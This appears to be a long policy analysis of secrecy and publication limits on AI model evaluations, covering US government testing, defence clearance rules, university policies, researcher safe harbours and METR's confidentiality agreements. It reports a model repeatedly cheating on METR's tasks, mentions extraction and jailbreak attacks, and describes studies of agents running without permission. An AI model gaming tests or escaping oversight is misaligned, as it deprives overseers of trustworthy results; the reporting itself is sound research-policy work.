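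The Kimi K3 report gave detailed results on dangerous capabilities. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and finished the attack in one of ten attempts. The most capable American models averaged 28.5 steps. In a public test of turning software flaws into working attacks, the American models achieved the most serious outcome on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks, and Kimi K3 on none. But UK AISI and CAISI did not name the American models, although CAISI had named the ones it used for comparison in May and earlier in July. The omission may reflect the instruction, the developers' wishes or UK AISI's own practice.

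Either the instruction did not cover Chinese models or somebody made exceptions. The instruction also did not stop the government from publishing average scores for the cyber abilities of America's best models.

### Letters from Congress

Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, made the first written challenge in a letter of 26 June to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). Budd agreed that the government had to protect critical infrastructure and keep adversaries from stealing American technology. But he argued that open findings help other researchers, and that CAISI's public reports had alerted businesses to weaknesses in DeepSeek's models. He asked that CAISI work alongside NSA and that the White House allow CAISI's research to be published "to the extent possible".

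Budd also wrote that the order lets the NSA director decide when to share assessments with developers and researchers. The order's text is less clear, because the phrase "such a determination" follows a sentence about both the threshold and the sharing. It most naturally refers to the threshold, since that sentence uses "determine" only for the threshold. If Budd is right, one intelligence official controls what researchers can learn from the classified tests, and if not, several agencies share the decision.

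Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, wrote to the Commerce Secretary on 13 August. He cited press reports that CAISI had been blocked from publishing assessments and had removed documents about its agreements with companies, and he asked for the reasons by 1 September (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, 2026). In early December, NIST's list of CAISI's news items omitted the May announcement, but it also omitted the Kimi K2 report, so the announcement's absence is weak evidence of deliberate removal.

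Khanna also complained that CAISI's latest reports on Chinese models no longer covered censorship and propaganda. CAISI had published such findings in 2025, as President Trump's AI Action Plan directed. Publishing how often a Chinese model repeats government talking points seems unlikely to help an attacker, so the omission needs another explanation, which could be as simple as a shortage of staff or time.

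CAISI also lost two directors. Collin Burns lasted four days in April, and the next director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. NIST's director took over as acting head. These departures may have slowed publication, so a gap in CAISI's output is not enough to show that the White House caused it.

### The unreleased testing framework

The order's 60 days ended on 1 August, and the White House said it had finished the voluntary framework by then. CBS News (2026) reported on 10 September that the White House still had not released the text. Developers could apparently join the scheme while their customers, competitors and legislators could not read its terms.

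Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, requested the records under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August and sued on 1 September. Its complaint in the federal court in Washington called the arrangement a "secret de facto regulatory regime", according to Law360's *Watchdog Sues To Unmask Feds' 'Secret' Frontier AI Review*. Allen (2026) sets out the nonprofit's case in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, arguing that the executive branch is choosing which companies may release products and which customers get early access, without legislation or outside oversight. The order forbids compulsory approval, but the framework's terms are secret, so outsiders cannot check whether it is voluntary in practice.

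The first response, 132 pages from the White House science office, had arrived by mid-September. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, found nearly everything of interest blacked out, except the names of officials who had taken part in the discussions.

Protect Democracy then narrowed its request to the framework itself, the terms for joining GOLD EAGLE (a related clearinghouse for software flaws), the identity of the trusted partners, and the legal authority for both schemes. On 30 October the Office of the National Cyber Director refused to release any of the records it had found, despite the September agreement with the nonprofit. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes the government's index of the withheld records.

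| Records | Pages | Grounds for refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Text of the voluntary framework, 31 July | 7 | National security classification; a cybersecurity law; privileged internal advice |
| Draft executive order, 24 May, which covers legal authority | 7 | Privileged internal advice |
| 28 messages to AI companies identifying trusted partners | 46 | National security classification; a cybersecurity law; confidential commercial information |

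The government therefore claims that 53 of the 60 pages are classified. The other seven pages are a draft that it identified as the record of its legal authority. It does not claim that this draft is classified, and withheld it because it contains legal and presidential advice. The index lists no record of the GOLD EAGLE terms.

The office wrote in its letter that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security", which is close to the wording for Top Secret. It also said that it could not separate out any part for release. US law requires agencies to release the parts of a record that they reasonably can, and a judge can inspect the documents privately to check whether an agency has done so. The judge can also review whether an official classified them properly, although courts usually defer to the government on the damage that disclosure would be expected to cause.

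If the government's messages to AI companies were classified when it sent them, the recipients needed clearances and approved systems. If officials classified them only after the request, Executive Order 13526 imposes stricter conditions, including the personal involvement of a senior official. Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on any of these grounds by 6 November.

The government could have published the main text and put only the threshold and the technical tests in a restricted annex. Developers and legislators could then have read who may take part, how long a review lasts and how a company can dispute a decision. The order already discloses the maximum access period of 30 days, and no harm from that has come to light.

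### CAISI's position by December 2026

CAISI is now CAISSI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, because the administration now calls AI "super intelligence". Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report on 12 October that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House.

*Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026), an Associated Press article from 8 November, cites two unnamed former officials who said the administration had recently asked the centre's officials to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared that the White House could alter or tone down findings to please the industry. Others thought being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and money. The centre's budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of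 UK AISI's.

The article also states, too broadly, that the centre has stopped publishing its research. In October, NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) gave companies ten voluntary practices for incidents in which AI agents act without authorisation. The ninth is to notify the government and the tenth is to share information publicly. Anyone may pass the document on, although NSA helped write it.

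On 24 November the centre asked for comments on a draft guide to the kind of study the invented team conducted. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) announced the consultation, which closes on 22 February 2027. Since November the centre has kept publishing advice on how to run tests, but it has not resumed reports devoted to American models. A university could follow the guide and publish its results while the centre kept its own private.

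### The arguments for and against the halt

Defenders of secrecy start with what the models can do. The House Republican Policy Committee's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* notes that new models may find unknown software flaws and write working attacks with little human help, and that seeing the models early makes the government more aware of the risks. The officials in the *Journal*'s account worried about misuse in cybersecurity and biology. The National Cyber Director's office also argued that the list of trusted partners comes from customer lists that companies supplied in confidence.

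These are good reasons for testing in secret and withholding working attacks, but weaker reasons for withholding overall scores. CAISI's reports never included the dangerous details, and its July report with UK AISI, published during the halt, gave averages for unnamed American models. An attacker who wants to know which model is best at hacking can also look at developers' system cards.

The classified threshold offers a better argument for the halt. Suppose three models score 1,150, 1,200 and 1,250 on a public cyber scale, and people learn that the government treats the top two as covered. The threshold must then be between 1,150 and 1,200, and a developer could try to avoid review by aiming just below it. Withholding cyber scores while the agencies set up the system would reduce this risk, but so would keeping the designations secret. The argument also does not apply to biology or to the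 strength of a model's safeguards.

Secrecy also becomes less valuable with time. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, recounts that Anthropic and the administration first tried to restrict access to Mythos, but experts soon recognised that other companies, including some in China, had similar capabilities or would shortly. A pause of several weeks might protect something, but after six months rivals may have models as capable as the ones CAISI tested.

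Opponents of the halt disagree about its main harm. Budd thinks it is the loss to researchers and to American competitiveness, while Protect Democracy worries about abuse of power. Deana El-Mallawany, its lead counsel, told Marcus that criteria known only to powerful political and business figures were "fertile ground for corruption", and for mistakes that greater openness could prevent. Allen adds that the administration has already retaliated against an AI company, a reference to Anthropic, which the Pentagon declared a supply-chain risk after a dispute over military uses of Claude.

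The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that NSA's director both sets the classified standard and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside can catch an error. This would be a problem even if everyone involved were honest. The paper proposes having the assessments checked by federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which have secure facilities and do not depend on AI companies for money. Cleared agencies would keep the final decision, and NIST would publish the criteria for trusted partners.

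This proposal accepts that the tests must be secret but would have the centres review them. The review would take time and money, and the centres depend on government contracts, so they are more independent of AI companies than of the agencies whose work they would review. It would also do little for the public unless the reviewers could say openly whether they agreed. Even so, the proposal would address security concerns better than full publication and make the results more credible than they are under the present arrangement.

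### What is classified and what is only unpublished

The word "classified" now appears in many accounts of American AI testing, but it applies to only some of the withheld material.

| Material | Why the public cannot see it |
|---|---|
| NSA's cyber benchmark and threshold | Classified, as the June order requires |
| NNSA's detailed findings on weapon design | Secret under the Atomic Energy Act, where they contain Restricted Data |
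| The framework and the names of trusted partners | The government claims they are classified; nobody outside has tested the claim |
| The draft order on legal authority | Legal and presidential privilege, with no claim of classification |
| CAISI's unclassified results on American models | Officials' choice, reportedly under the June instruction, and in some cases companies' confidentiality |
| Recent findings on Chinese censorship, if CAISI has any | Unexplained |

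The fifth row probably covers a lot. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes the centre's job as leading "unclassified evaluations" of capabilities that may threaten national security. The May agreements permit classified tests, but NIST has not said how many of the 40 or more evaluations were classified.

An official can lift an instruction not to publish with a phone call, while a classified report must first be declassified or have a public version approved. The legal protection for unclassified results is weaker than it looks. NIST's scientific integrity order forbids its managers to suppress objective results, but the reported instruction came from the White House, and an agency's internal order probably doesn't bind officials there. A freedom-of-information request for an unclassified score would at least force the government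 to name an exemption if it withheld the score, which it doesn't have to do when it decides not to publish.

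## Publication rules for contractors and universities

Government funding can come with publication rules even for researchers outside government. According to a *Presidential Address* to the Association for Public Policy Analysis and Management, scholars who choose their own projects own the results and decide where and how to publish them, though they may not own the data. A researcher hired to do a study has only the freedom the contract allows.

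### The disclosure clause in US defence contracts

Suppose the Pentagon hires a company to run the invented uplift study. The contract will probably include a standard clause, DFARS's *Disclosure of Information* (2016). (DFARS is the set of rules the Pentagon adds to ordinary federal purchasing rules.) The clause forbids the company to release unclassified information about the contract, or about any related programme, to anyone outside its own organisation. There are three exceptions:

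- The contracting officer, the official who manages the contract, has approved the release in writing.
- The information was already public.
- The contracting officer has determined in writing that the project is fundamental research, and the project involves no "covered defense information", a category of unclassified material that contractors must protect.

This ban covers the headline result, the comparison group's result and even the number of participants, as well as hazardous details. It also covers private conversations, so the team could not warn the model's developer about a weak safeguard, or show a puzzling result to a virologist at another organisation, without asking first.

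A request for approval must identify the information, the medium and the purpose of the release, and must reach the contracting officer at least ten business days before the proposed date. The clause lists no grounds for refusal and provides no appeal. It also sets no deadline for the officer's answer, so never replying has the same effect as refusing. The company must put a similar requirement in every subcontract, and subcontractors must send their requests through the company. A university laboratory that handles one part of the study could therefore come under the clause without ever dealing with the Pentagon.

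The clause is still in force after this year's rewrite of federal purchasing rules. The Department of War's *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 40* (2026), a July memo, reprints it with the same three exceptions. Contracting officers must include it when a contractor will see or produce unclassified information that "may be sensitive and inappropriate for release to the public". A study of whether AI helps novices with dangerous biology would almost certainly involve such information.

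### From draft to "approved for public release"

The contracting officer often can't decide alone whether something can be published. The Department of Defense's *Security and Policy Review of DoD Information for Public Release* (2014), last amended in 2022, requires some material to go to a central office, the Defense Office of Prepublication and Security Review (DOPSR). That material includes official information that could become "an item of national or international interest", and technical data on subjects such as computer security or defence against biological warfare if nobody has yet decided who may read it. Parts of the department can clear less prominent material themselves.

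Suppose the team finishes a technical paper on Monday 1 March 2027. Its progress might look like this:

1. **1 March.** The team sends the paper to the contracting officer, says which journal it is for and explains why it wants to publish.
2. **1–15 March.** The sponsoring office checks the paper for classified and other protected information. It must consider whether harmless facts in the paper could reveal something sensitive when a reader combines them with public data. It must also make sure that the paper reflects the organisation's policy position.
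3. **15 March.** A government official signs the clearance form and sends DOPSR the full and final text. Contractors may not sign this form.
4. **15 March–5 April.** DOPSR reviews the paper. Technical papers must arrive at least 15 working days before the submitter needs an answer.
5. **5 April.** If all goes well, DOPSR clears the paper, the contracting officer approves its release and the team submits it to the journal.

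This schedule takes five weeks, but only the researchers and the sponsoring office have fixed deadlines. DOPSR can take longer if a paper is complex or another agency needs to read it, and can return a paper unread if it arrives too late. Speeches need five working days' notice, ordinary articles need ten, and books and other long manuscripts need 30. An abstract published ahead of the paper needs its own clearance. If the journal's reviewers ask for a new analysis, the team will have to seek approval again for the new results.

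DOPSR can clear the paper, clear it with optional recommendations, clear it with binding amendments or refuse clearance. Binding amendments appear in red, with red brackets around passages the authors must delete. DOPSR occasionally requires authors to add wording as well. If they don't make the required changes, the clearance is void.

The requester has 60 days to appeal in writing against a refusal or a binding amendment, so an appeal against a decision of 5 April would be due by 4 June. The department's Director of Administration and Management is the final authority. Officials should resolve appeals as quickly as possible, but the instruction sets no deadline. Because the right of appeal belongs to the "requester" and a government official has to sign the original request, the researchers may need to persuade the sponsoring office to appeal for them.

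The policy part of the review threatens an evaluator's independence more than the security part does. DOPSR checks that a paper does not conflict with established policies or programmes of the Pentagon or the wider government. If the Pentagon were already buying the model that the team found dangerous, a reviewer could object to the finding without identifying anything an attacker could use. DOPSR sometimes clears papers with a disclaimer that the views are the author's own, so authors can sometimes publish views that differ from government policy, but they do not have full editorial control.

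The review is narrower for outsiders who submit work voluntarily. DOPSR checks for classified information and for technical data subject to export or release controls, and the instruction does not provide for a policy review. An independent university team worried about including something secret could therefore get its work checked without needing the Pentagon to agree with its conclusions.

### Distribution statements

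Distribution Statement A ("Approved for public release") is one of six labels used on Pentagon technical documents to show who may receive them. An unclassified report can carry any of the six.

| Statement | Who may read the document |
|---|---|
| A | Anyone |
| B | US government agencies |
| C | US government agencies and their contractors |
| D | The Defense Department and its US contractors |
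| E | The Defense Department only |
| F | Only people approved by the office that controls the document, or by a higher authority |

Statements B to F also give a reason for the restriction, a date and the controlling office, which can consider requests from other readers. The reason might be that the document describes a vulnerability or contains a company's proprietary information.

These labels let an agency share a sensitive report without classifying it, and engineers can read one marked C without a security clearance. But access depends on a reader's employer and contracts, which don't always match who needs the information. Under Statement D, an unrelated weapons manufacturer could read the uplift study without asking permission, but CAISSI's staff would have to ask. UK AISI would have to ask under every statement except A.

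Statements B to F also define part of what contractors must protect. According to the Department of War's memo, technical information with a military or space application counts as "controlled technical information" if it meets the criteria for any of these statements. Contractors must keep such material on computers that meet a federal security standard and report a cyber incident within 72 hours of discovering it. This is routine for a large defence firm, but a small AI evaluator might need new computers and staff before it could accept the work.

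### RAND's rules and its studies of AI and biological weapons

RAND often works for clients with rules like these. It runs four federally funded research and development centres, three for the Pentagon and one for the Department of Homeland Security. According to *FFRDCs* (2025), a primer by MITRE, another nonprofit that operates them, these centres get special access to government data. In return, they must be free of organisational conflicts of interest and may not compete with industry for most government work. The data can make a test more realistic, but a researcher may be unable to publish the explanation of why it is realistic.

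RAND says that it does classified research for the US government but that most of its work is unclassified and free online. RAND's *Research Integrity* promises to publish findings openly and disclose who paid for published research. RAND's *Standards for High-Quality and Objective Research and Analysis*, revised in 2022, tells teams to document their data, methods, results and limitations "to the greatest extent feasible".

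These are good general commitments, but they don't set a time limit for a sponsor's review or rule out a veto. "Most" is also not very informative, because RAND studies health and education as well as defence and could publish most of its research while withholding much of its work on weapons. A report's funding statement is a better guide, since work without a defence contract does not need clearance under the Pentagon's clause. RAND uses gifts and its endowment to fund some projects that are too new or urgent to attract a client.

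RAND's best-known study in this area, by Mouton, Lucas and Guest (January 2024), was a red-team exercise, in which people play the part of attackers. Small teams planned a biological attack, some using only the internet and others also using one of two AI models. Experts scored the plans and found no statistically significant difference in viability between the two groups. RAND published the design and the scores but not the plans. It called the models "LLM A" and "LLM B", which protected the developers more than the public, as UK AISI's colour codes did a few months later. All models from that period are now long out of date.

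In a 2025 RAND paper, Brent and McKelvey made the more worrying argument that safety assessments had overestimated how far a lack of hands-on skill would hold novices back, and that models already increased the risk of biological weapons. This time they named the models: Llama 3.1 405B, ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anyone with enough computing power can still test the claim on Llama, because its weights are public.

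The 2025 paper assessed the advice that models gave in conversations with its authors. Unlike the study by Hong and colleagues, it did not compare people with and without AI. That study's null result does not refute the RAND paper, because a model can give good advice that novices fail to follow. RAND's release of the names helped outsiders judge the evidence but could not make up for the missing comparison group.

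### NSDD-189 and the fundamental-research exemption

Universities have more freedom under National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189), which President Reagan issued in September 1985, when officials worried that the Soviet Union was learning from open American science. Under the directive, the government should classify the results of federally funded fundamental research if national security requires controlling them. Otherwise, it should leave the conduct and reporting of the research unrestricted, except where a statute provides differently.

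The directive defines fundamental research as basic and applied research in science and engineering whose results are ordinarily published and shared widely, as distinct from proprietary research and industrial development. The definition depends mainly on openness, so very practical studies and studies with alarming results can qualify. NSDD-189 is a presidential policy that a later president could withdraw, but the Pentagon's disclosure clause still relies on it for the exception described above.

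Recent security measures keep this principle but add earlier checks. *The War Department Strengthens Measures to Protect DOW‑Funded Research* announced new steps against foreign influence and theft of intellectual property. The department's accompanying *Decision Matrix to Inform Fundamental Research Proposal Mitigation Decisions* guides security reviews of proposals selected for possible funding. These reviews can change a project before it starts, but they do not cover the finished manuscript.

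The US Export Administration Regulations, which the Commerce Department enforces, contain a related exemption for technology or software that results from fundamental research and is "intended to be published". The exemption matters even if nothing leaves the country, because the regulations treat showing controlled technology to a foreign citizen in an American laboratory as an export to that person's country.

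Suppose a sponsor offers a university money for the uplift study on condition that it approves any publication. Accepting could have these effects:

1. The researchers are no longer free to publish, because the sponsor can refuse.
2. The results therefore don't count as "intended to be published", even if the sponsor expects to approve everything.
3. The exemption no longer applies, so the university has to check whether any of the results are controlled technology.
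4. If some are, it may need a government licence before a foreign student on the team can see them.
5. Until it has the licence, it must keep that student away from part of the project.

The results can lose the exemption even if the sponsor never uses its veto. If the sponsor later gives up that right, the results can qualify again.

The regulations let a sponsor review a manuscript before publication without affecting the exemption, provided the sole purpose is to make sure the researchers have not accidentally revealed proprietary information that the sponsor gave them. They also allow a temporary delay to protect patent rights. Giving a developer thirty days to find and remove its own confidential data therefore need not affect the exemption. But if the contract also lets the developer remove findings that might damage its reputation, the review no longer has that sole purpose. A separate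 provision allows federal agencies and federally funded research centres to run their own clearance systems for their scientists.

Without the exemption, a result is not necessarily controlled, let alone secret. Export rules do not normally restrict technical information such as a success rate, but they might restrict detailed instructions for working with a listed pathogen. The invented study uses harmless materials, so its transcripts may not need a licence, but the university would have to check.

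The exemption covers only results that researchers intend to publish, so it excludes a test set they plan to keep sealed for safety, even at a university with no sponsor restrictions. If the test questions contain controlled technology, sharing them with a vetted foreign laboratory may require a licence. The exemption also would not cover technical information that a developer shared with the team in confidence, because it applies to results and not inputs.

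### University policies on restricted research

Many American universities refuse publication vetoes as a matter of policy, partly to avoid these problems. Stanford's Openness in Research policy generally bars projects that require secrecy. It allows a delay of up to 90 days for patenting or sponsor comment, provided there is no reason at the start to expect the sponsor to suppress the work or demand substantive changes. A project also counts as secret if confidential data are so central that a researcher without access to them could not participate fully in the intellectual work.

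This could be a problem for the uplift team. A university group could probably accept a confidential note about how a developer's safeguards work and leave it out of the paper. But if only two members could read the transcripts, and the transcripts were the main evidence, Stanford might regard the whole study as secret research. The policy mainly protects students and colleagues from exclusion, but it can also stop a university from taking on work that nobody could responsibly do openly.

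MIT deals with this by favouring open research on its main campus and doing classified and other restricted work at Lincoln Laboratory, which it runs at a separate site.

Policies like these protect researchers only if someone reads the contract before signing it. The University of Utah advises researchers with Pentagon funding to check their award terms for publication review and security conditions. At the proposal stage, a team can ask for a written determination that its work is fundamental research, but it has much less bargaining power if it discovers the disclosure clause after finishing the study.

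### Testing public models without an agreement

An academic who buys ordinary access to a model does not need approval from a sponsor or the developer to publish. A study with human participants usually needs approval from the university's ethics board, but the board protects the participants and does not approve the conclusions.

The disadvantage is that academics normally test the model with its safeguards on and without access to the developer's internal results, and the company may change the model halfway through the study. A "no uplift" result could mean that the model lacks the ability or that the safeguards hid it. Academics can remove much of this doubt by testing a downloaded open-weight model, but the result will then apply to that model and not to the leading closed ones.

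Companies can also close researchers' accounts. Their terms of service commonly forbid attempts to bypass safeguards, and automated filters may not distinguish honest tests from misuse. Midjourney, which makes an AI image generator, repeatedly suspended the artist Reid Southen while he was investigating whether its model reproduced images from films.

Suspensions would waste time in an uplift study, and they could also make the model look less helpful by removing the participants who use it most effectively. Suppose 40 novices use the model and 24 of them, or 60%, would succeed if nobody were suspended. The company suspends ten for asking pointed questions, including eight of those 24. Of the remaining 30, only 16 succeed, or 53%. If the team counts the suspended participants as failures, the rate drops to 40%.

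American researchers may also fear legal claims for breaking terms of service, for unauthorised computer access or for bypassing a technical protection under copyright law. Since 2022 the Justice Department has told prosecutors not to bring computer-access charges over good-faith security research. The policy does not stop companies from suing, and it's unclear whether testing a model for bias or dangerous biological advice counts as security research. In 2024 the US Copyright Office recommended against granting a request to exempt research on AI trustworthiness from the ban on bypassing technical protections.

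### The safe-harbour proposal and what companies have adopted

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre et al., 2024) proposes that AI companies promise not to sue independent researchers or suspend their accounts for good-faith research that follows accepted rules for disclosing vulnerabilities. It calls the first promise a legal safe harbour and the second a technical safe harbour. More than 300 people signed an open letter supporting the proposal.

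One objection to both promises is that malicious users would call themselves researchers. This is less of a problem for the legal promise, because a court can look at what somebody did, and a person who used a model to hurt someone would not qualify. It is a serious problem for the technical promise, because the company has to decide whether to block an account before it knows what the user intends. Longpre and colleagues suggested letting trusted outside bodies, such as universities, vouch for researchers, or at least giving suspended researchers a transparent appeal. Vouching would help a professor more than a tester with no institution, and the appeal might come too late to save an eight-week trial.

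Protecting researchers from punishment doesn't ensure that anyone acts on their reports. In 2023 researchers found that a simple request could make ChatGPT print passages from its training data, including personal details. They told OpenAI and waited 90 days before publishing. This worked because they knew whom to tell and the flaw concerned one company's product. A technique for bypassing safeguards may work on models from several companies, and a researcher who tells only one of them leaves the others exposed.

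*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) proposes a standard form for flaw reports, rules of conduct for the people who submit them, and disclosure programmes that cover all kinds of AI flaws, not only conventional security bugs. It also proposes a coordination centre to pass each report on to every affected company. Such a centre could send the invented team's prompting method to several developers before publication. It would also hold a large collection of working attacks, so it would need very good security.

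Companies have adopted parts of these ideas. The widest written commitment is in the European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025. Developers that follow its safety chapter promise to give some independent evaluators free access to their models and not to retaliate against them, legally or technically, for publishing their findings. The evaluators must meet conditions, such as following the company's disclosure procedure and not deliberately creating a serious risk to public safety. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the full code, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

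This goes further than a bug bounty because it protects publication as well as testing. But companies choose which evaluators to admit, so someone who just buys a subscription may not have the same protection.

Bounty programmes can leave researchers less free to publish than ordinary customers are. In 2025 OpenAI offered $25,000 for a single prompt that could defeat the biological safeguards on one of its models. It selected the participants and required them to sign a non-disclosure agreement covering their prompts, the model's answers and their findings. In return, participants had permission to attempt something that might otherwise have led OpenAI to close their accounts.

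### The uplift study under three arrangements

Under a defence contract with the usual disclosure clause, the team would need written approval to publish anything new, even the harmless headline result. A sensible sponsor would clear that result and the comparison group's result under Statement A. It might put the breakdown by step and the test questions in a report marked Statement C, which other agencies and their contractors could read. The team could formally challenge these choices only by appealing within the Pentagon. If the contracting officer had instead agreed in writing at the start that the project was fundamental research, the clause would not restrict which results the team could publish.

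With an ordinary government grant to a university, the team could publish the headline, the comparison, the breakdown and its method without the funder's permission. It would decide for itself whether the questions and prompts were too hazardous to publish. Some grants include special conditions, so the award letter still matters. A British team with money from UK AISI should check whether the institute has to approve a draft or may only comment on it. The team would still need the developer to lend it any unreleased model, and the developer could ask for a veto over publication in return. If the university agreed, it could lose the export exemption even though the government had placed no restriction on the work.

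Without a contract, the team would have to wait for the model's release and test the version that customers get. It could then publish the score, name the model and criticise the developer as soon as it finished, subject to its own judgement about hazards and its promises to participants. A positive result would be strong evidence because novices had succeeded despite the safeguards, but a null result would be weak evidence of what the model could do without them. Either result would come too late to affect the decision to release the model.

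## Confidentiality agreements between evaluators and AI companies

Agreements between evaluators and AI companies are usually confidential, so outsiders learn about their terms mostly from notes that evaluators attach to their reports. Some of the most detailed notes come from METR, a nonprofit that studies whether developers could lose control of their AI agents. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 model evaluations since March 2023. METR carried out 12 of them in partnership with a developer and the other three, all of downloadable Chinese models, without any company's involvement.

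### The terms of an agreement

Suppose the hypothetical uplift team asks a developer to lend it an unreleased model. They first have to agree on which version of the model the team gets, for how long, with which safeguards switched off, and whether the team can read the model's chain of thought (the working it writes out before it answers). The team may also want a promise that the developer won't keep its queries. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) recommends a procedure for requesting more access during the work, in which the developer would have to give a reason for any refusal. Without such a procedure, a team that finds something unexpected may have no right to follow it up.

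The definition of confidential information can matter more than any clause about publication. A broad definition covers everything the evaluation team learns that is not already public. This includes the team's success rates in tests of an unreleased model, so the team needs the developer's consent to publish them. A confidentiality clause can therefore give the developer a veto over publication without mentioning publication. A narrower definition would list what the developer wants to protect, such as the model's size or the design of its safeguards, and leave the team free to publish its results.

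The developer will also want to read the draft. It matters who reads it, because an engineer can spot a trade secret or a factual mistake, while a communications department's job is to protect the company's reputation. If the agreement sets no deadline for comments, the developer can delay the report until after the launch by not answering, much as a Pentagon contracting officer can.

The two sides then need to agree on what the developer may remove. Trade secrets and security details are fairly narrow categories, but "any non-public information" could cover the whole study. A developer with the right to remove that much could in effect block publication, even without a separate right to do so.

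Even the existence of a study may be confidential. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of information, from public to "internally siloed". At the most restricted level, only the researchers directly involved know which developer's unreleased model they are testing, what it can do and when the tests will happen, and they refer to the model by a codename. This secrecy is reasonable before a launch, when a test date could reveal to competitors that a new model is close. It is hard to justify a year later, so the agreement should state when it ends.

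Some terms affect how freely an evaluator can write its report, even though they don't govern the text itself. Charnock and colleagues recommend legal protection for testing within the agreed scope, and exceptions to confidentiality for whistleblowers. They also recommend a procedure for court orders that demand confidential material, in which the evaluator warns the developer where the law allows. To reduce conflicts of interest, they suggest a waiting period before evaluators can take jobs at a company they have assessed. METR avoids one such conflict by taking no money from AI companies. It also refuses donations from frontier developers' employees, though it accepts a lot of free model use from the companies.

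### METR's reports on OpenAI's models

METR did its first work on GPT-4 and Claude under NDA, and *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* explains that METR could not disclose its findings outside the companies. By 2025 METR was publishing long reports on OpenAI's models, but it worked under a standard NDA, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve the text because METR had received sensitive information. These terms applied to the reports on GPT-5 in August 2025, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025 and GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026.

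METR staff member Lucas Sato listed what came out of the GPT-5 report in a reply on the forum LessWrong:

- details and exact wording from an "assurance checklist"
- some longer extracts from the model's reasoning
- some context about an interim report that METR had given OpenAI on 1 August, six days before publication

Sato added that none of these redactions affected METR's conclusions or tone.

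METR used the answers to the checklist's questions to judge whether its own tests might be misleading. According to its *Progress Report* (2025), OpenAI's answers made METR more confident in its results. So the redactions affected some of METR's evidence, even if they did not change its conclusions.

METR was more open about the checklist in its GPT-5.1-Codex-Max report, which summarised OpenAI's assurances in a table. One was that OpenAI had not directly trained the model to hide misaligned reasoning. METR wrote that it had assumed these statements were true and had not verified them. For one of its own assumptions, however, METR wrote in the table only that OpenAI "shared confidential information".

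That assumption supported the report's forecast. METR measures models by their time horizon, which is how long a skilled human takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. To estimate an upper limit on the horizon of any OpenAI model over the next six months, METR allowed for the possibility that OpenAI had been using an equally capable model internally 60 days before the release. This gave a worst case of 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026, and METR set a more cautious limit of 20 hours. It had chosen the 60-day figure before OpenAI told it anything relevant, and the confidential information then made it more confident in the limit. Readers could follow the arithmetic and later compare the forecast with new models, but they could not tell how much the confidential information should have reassured them.

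The Codex-Max report also gives dates, which show how little time such an agreement can leave:

| November 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 4 | METR gets an early version of the model |
| 5 | METR gets a version with visible reasoning, without a guarantee that OpenAI will not retain its data, and sends the checklist |
| 7 | METR gets another version |
| 10 | OpenAI answers the most important questions |
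| 11 | OpenAI tells METR that the version of 7 November is final |
| 12 | OpenAI warns that a bug may have affected that version and recommends repeating the tests |
| 14 | METR sends OpenAI a preliminary report |
| 19 | METR publishes |

OpenAI's review took at most five days, so it did not cause a long delay. A bigger problem was the short time METR had between the bug warning and the preliminary report, which was two days. When the launch date is fixed, a fixed review period before it leaves less time for testing.

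The GPT-5.6 Sol report best illustrates what OpenAI's legal power covered. The model cheated on the tasks so often that METR could not get a reliable time horizon. The estimate was about 11.3 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success, and 71 hours (with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours) if it left those attempts out. METR concluded that the model was not far beyond the state of the art, based partly on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and partly on other test scores that OpenAI had shared.

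METR was free to publish anything that depended only on information that had since become public. Once the model was on sale, this would have included results from tests that any customer could run, but not conclusions that relied on unpublished scores or on the incidents inside OpenAI that METR used to judge the model's behaviour. OpenAI could therefore have blocked the judgement that policymakers most needed, leaving METR free to publish only numbers it did not believe.

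METR reports that it had an "informal understanding" with OpenAI that the reviewers would check for confidential information and intellectual property, not approve conclusions about safety. It says it made no changes to its conclusions, takeaways or tone because of the review. But it warned that OpenAI would have had the legal right to stop it from sharing conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information, and that the public should not rely on the evaluation as formal oversight.

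The June 2026 warning repeats the November 2025 one almost word for word, so the understanding had apparently not become a contractual right in those seven months. All three reports also reached fairly reassuring conclusions about the catastrophic risks METR was studying. They are good evidence that OpenAI's reviewers left acceptable findings alone, but they don't show what the reviewers would have done with a finding that could delay a launch.

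### The Frontier Risk Report and silent exit

METR got better terms for a report that covered several companies at once. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let it study the AI agents they used internally. The question was whether such agents could start running without the company's knowledge or permission. The process had five steps:

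1. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought, and answered questions about how it used and monitored AI.
2. METR wrote a private report for each company.
3. Each company decided which of its non-public information METR could disclose.
4. METR wrote the public report.
5. A week before the planned publication date, METR sent the companies a draft as a courtesy. It made minor edits for accuracy and added some information in response to their comments.

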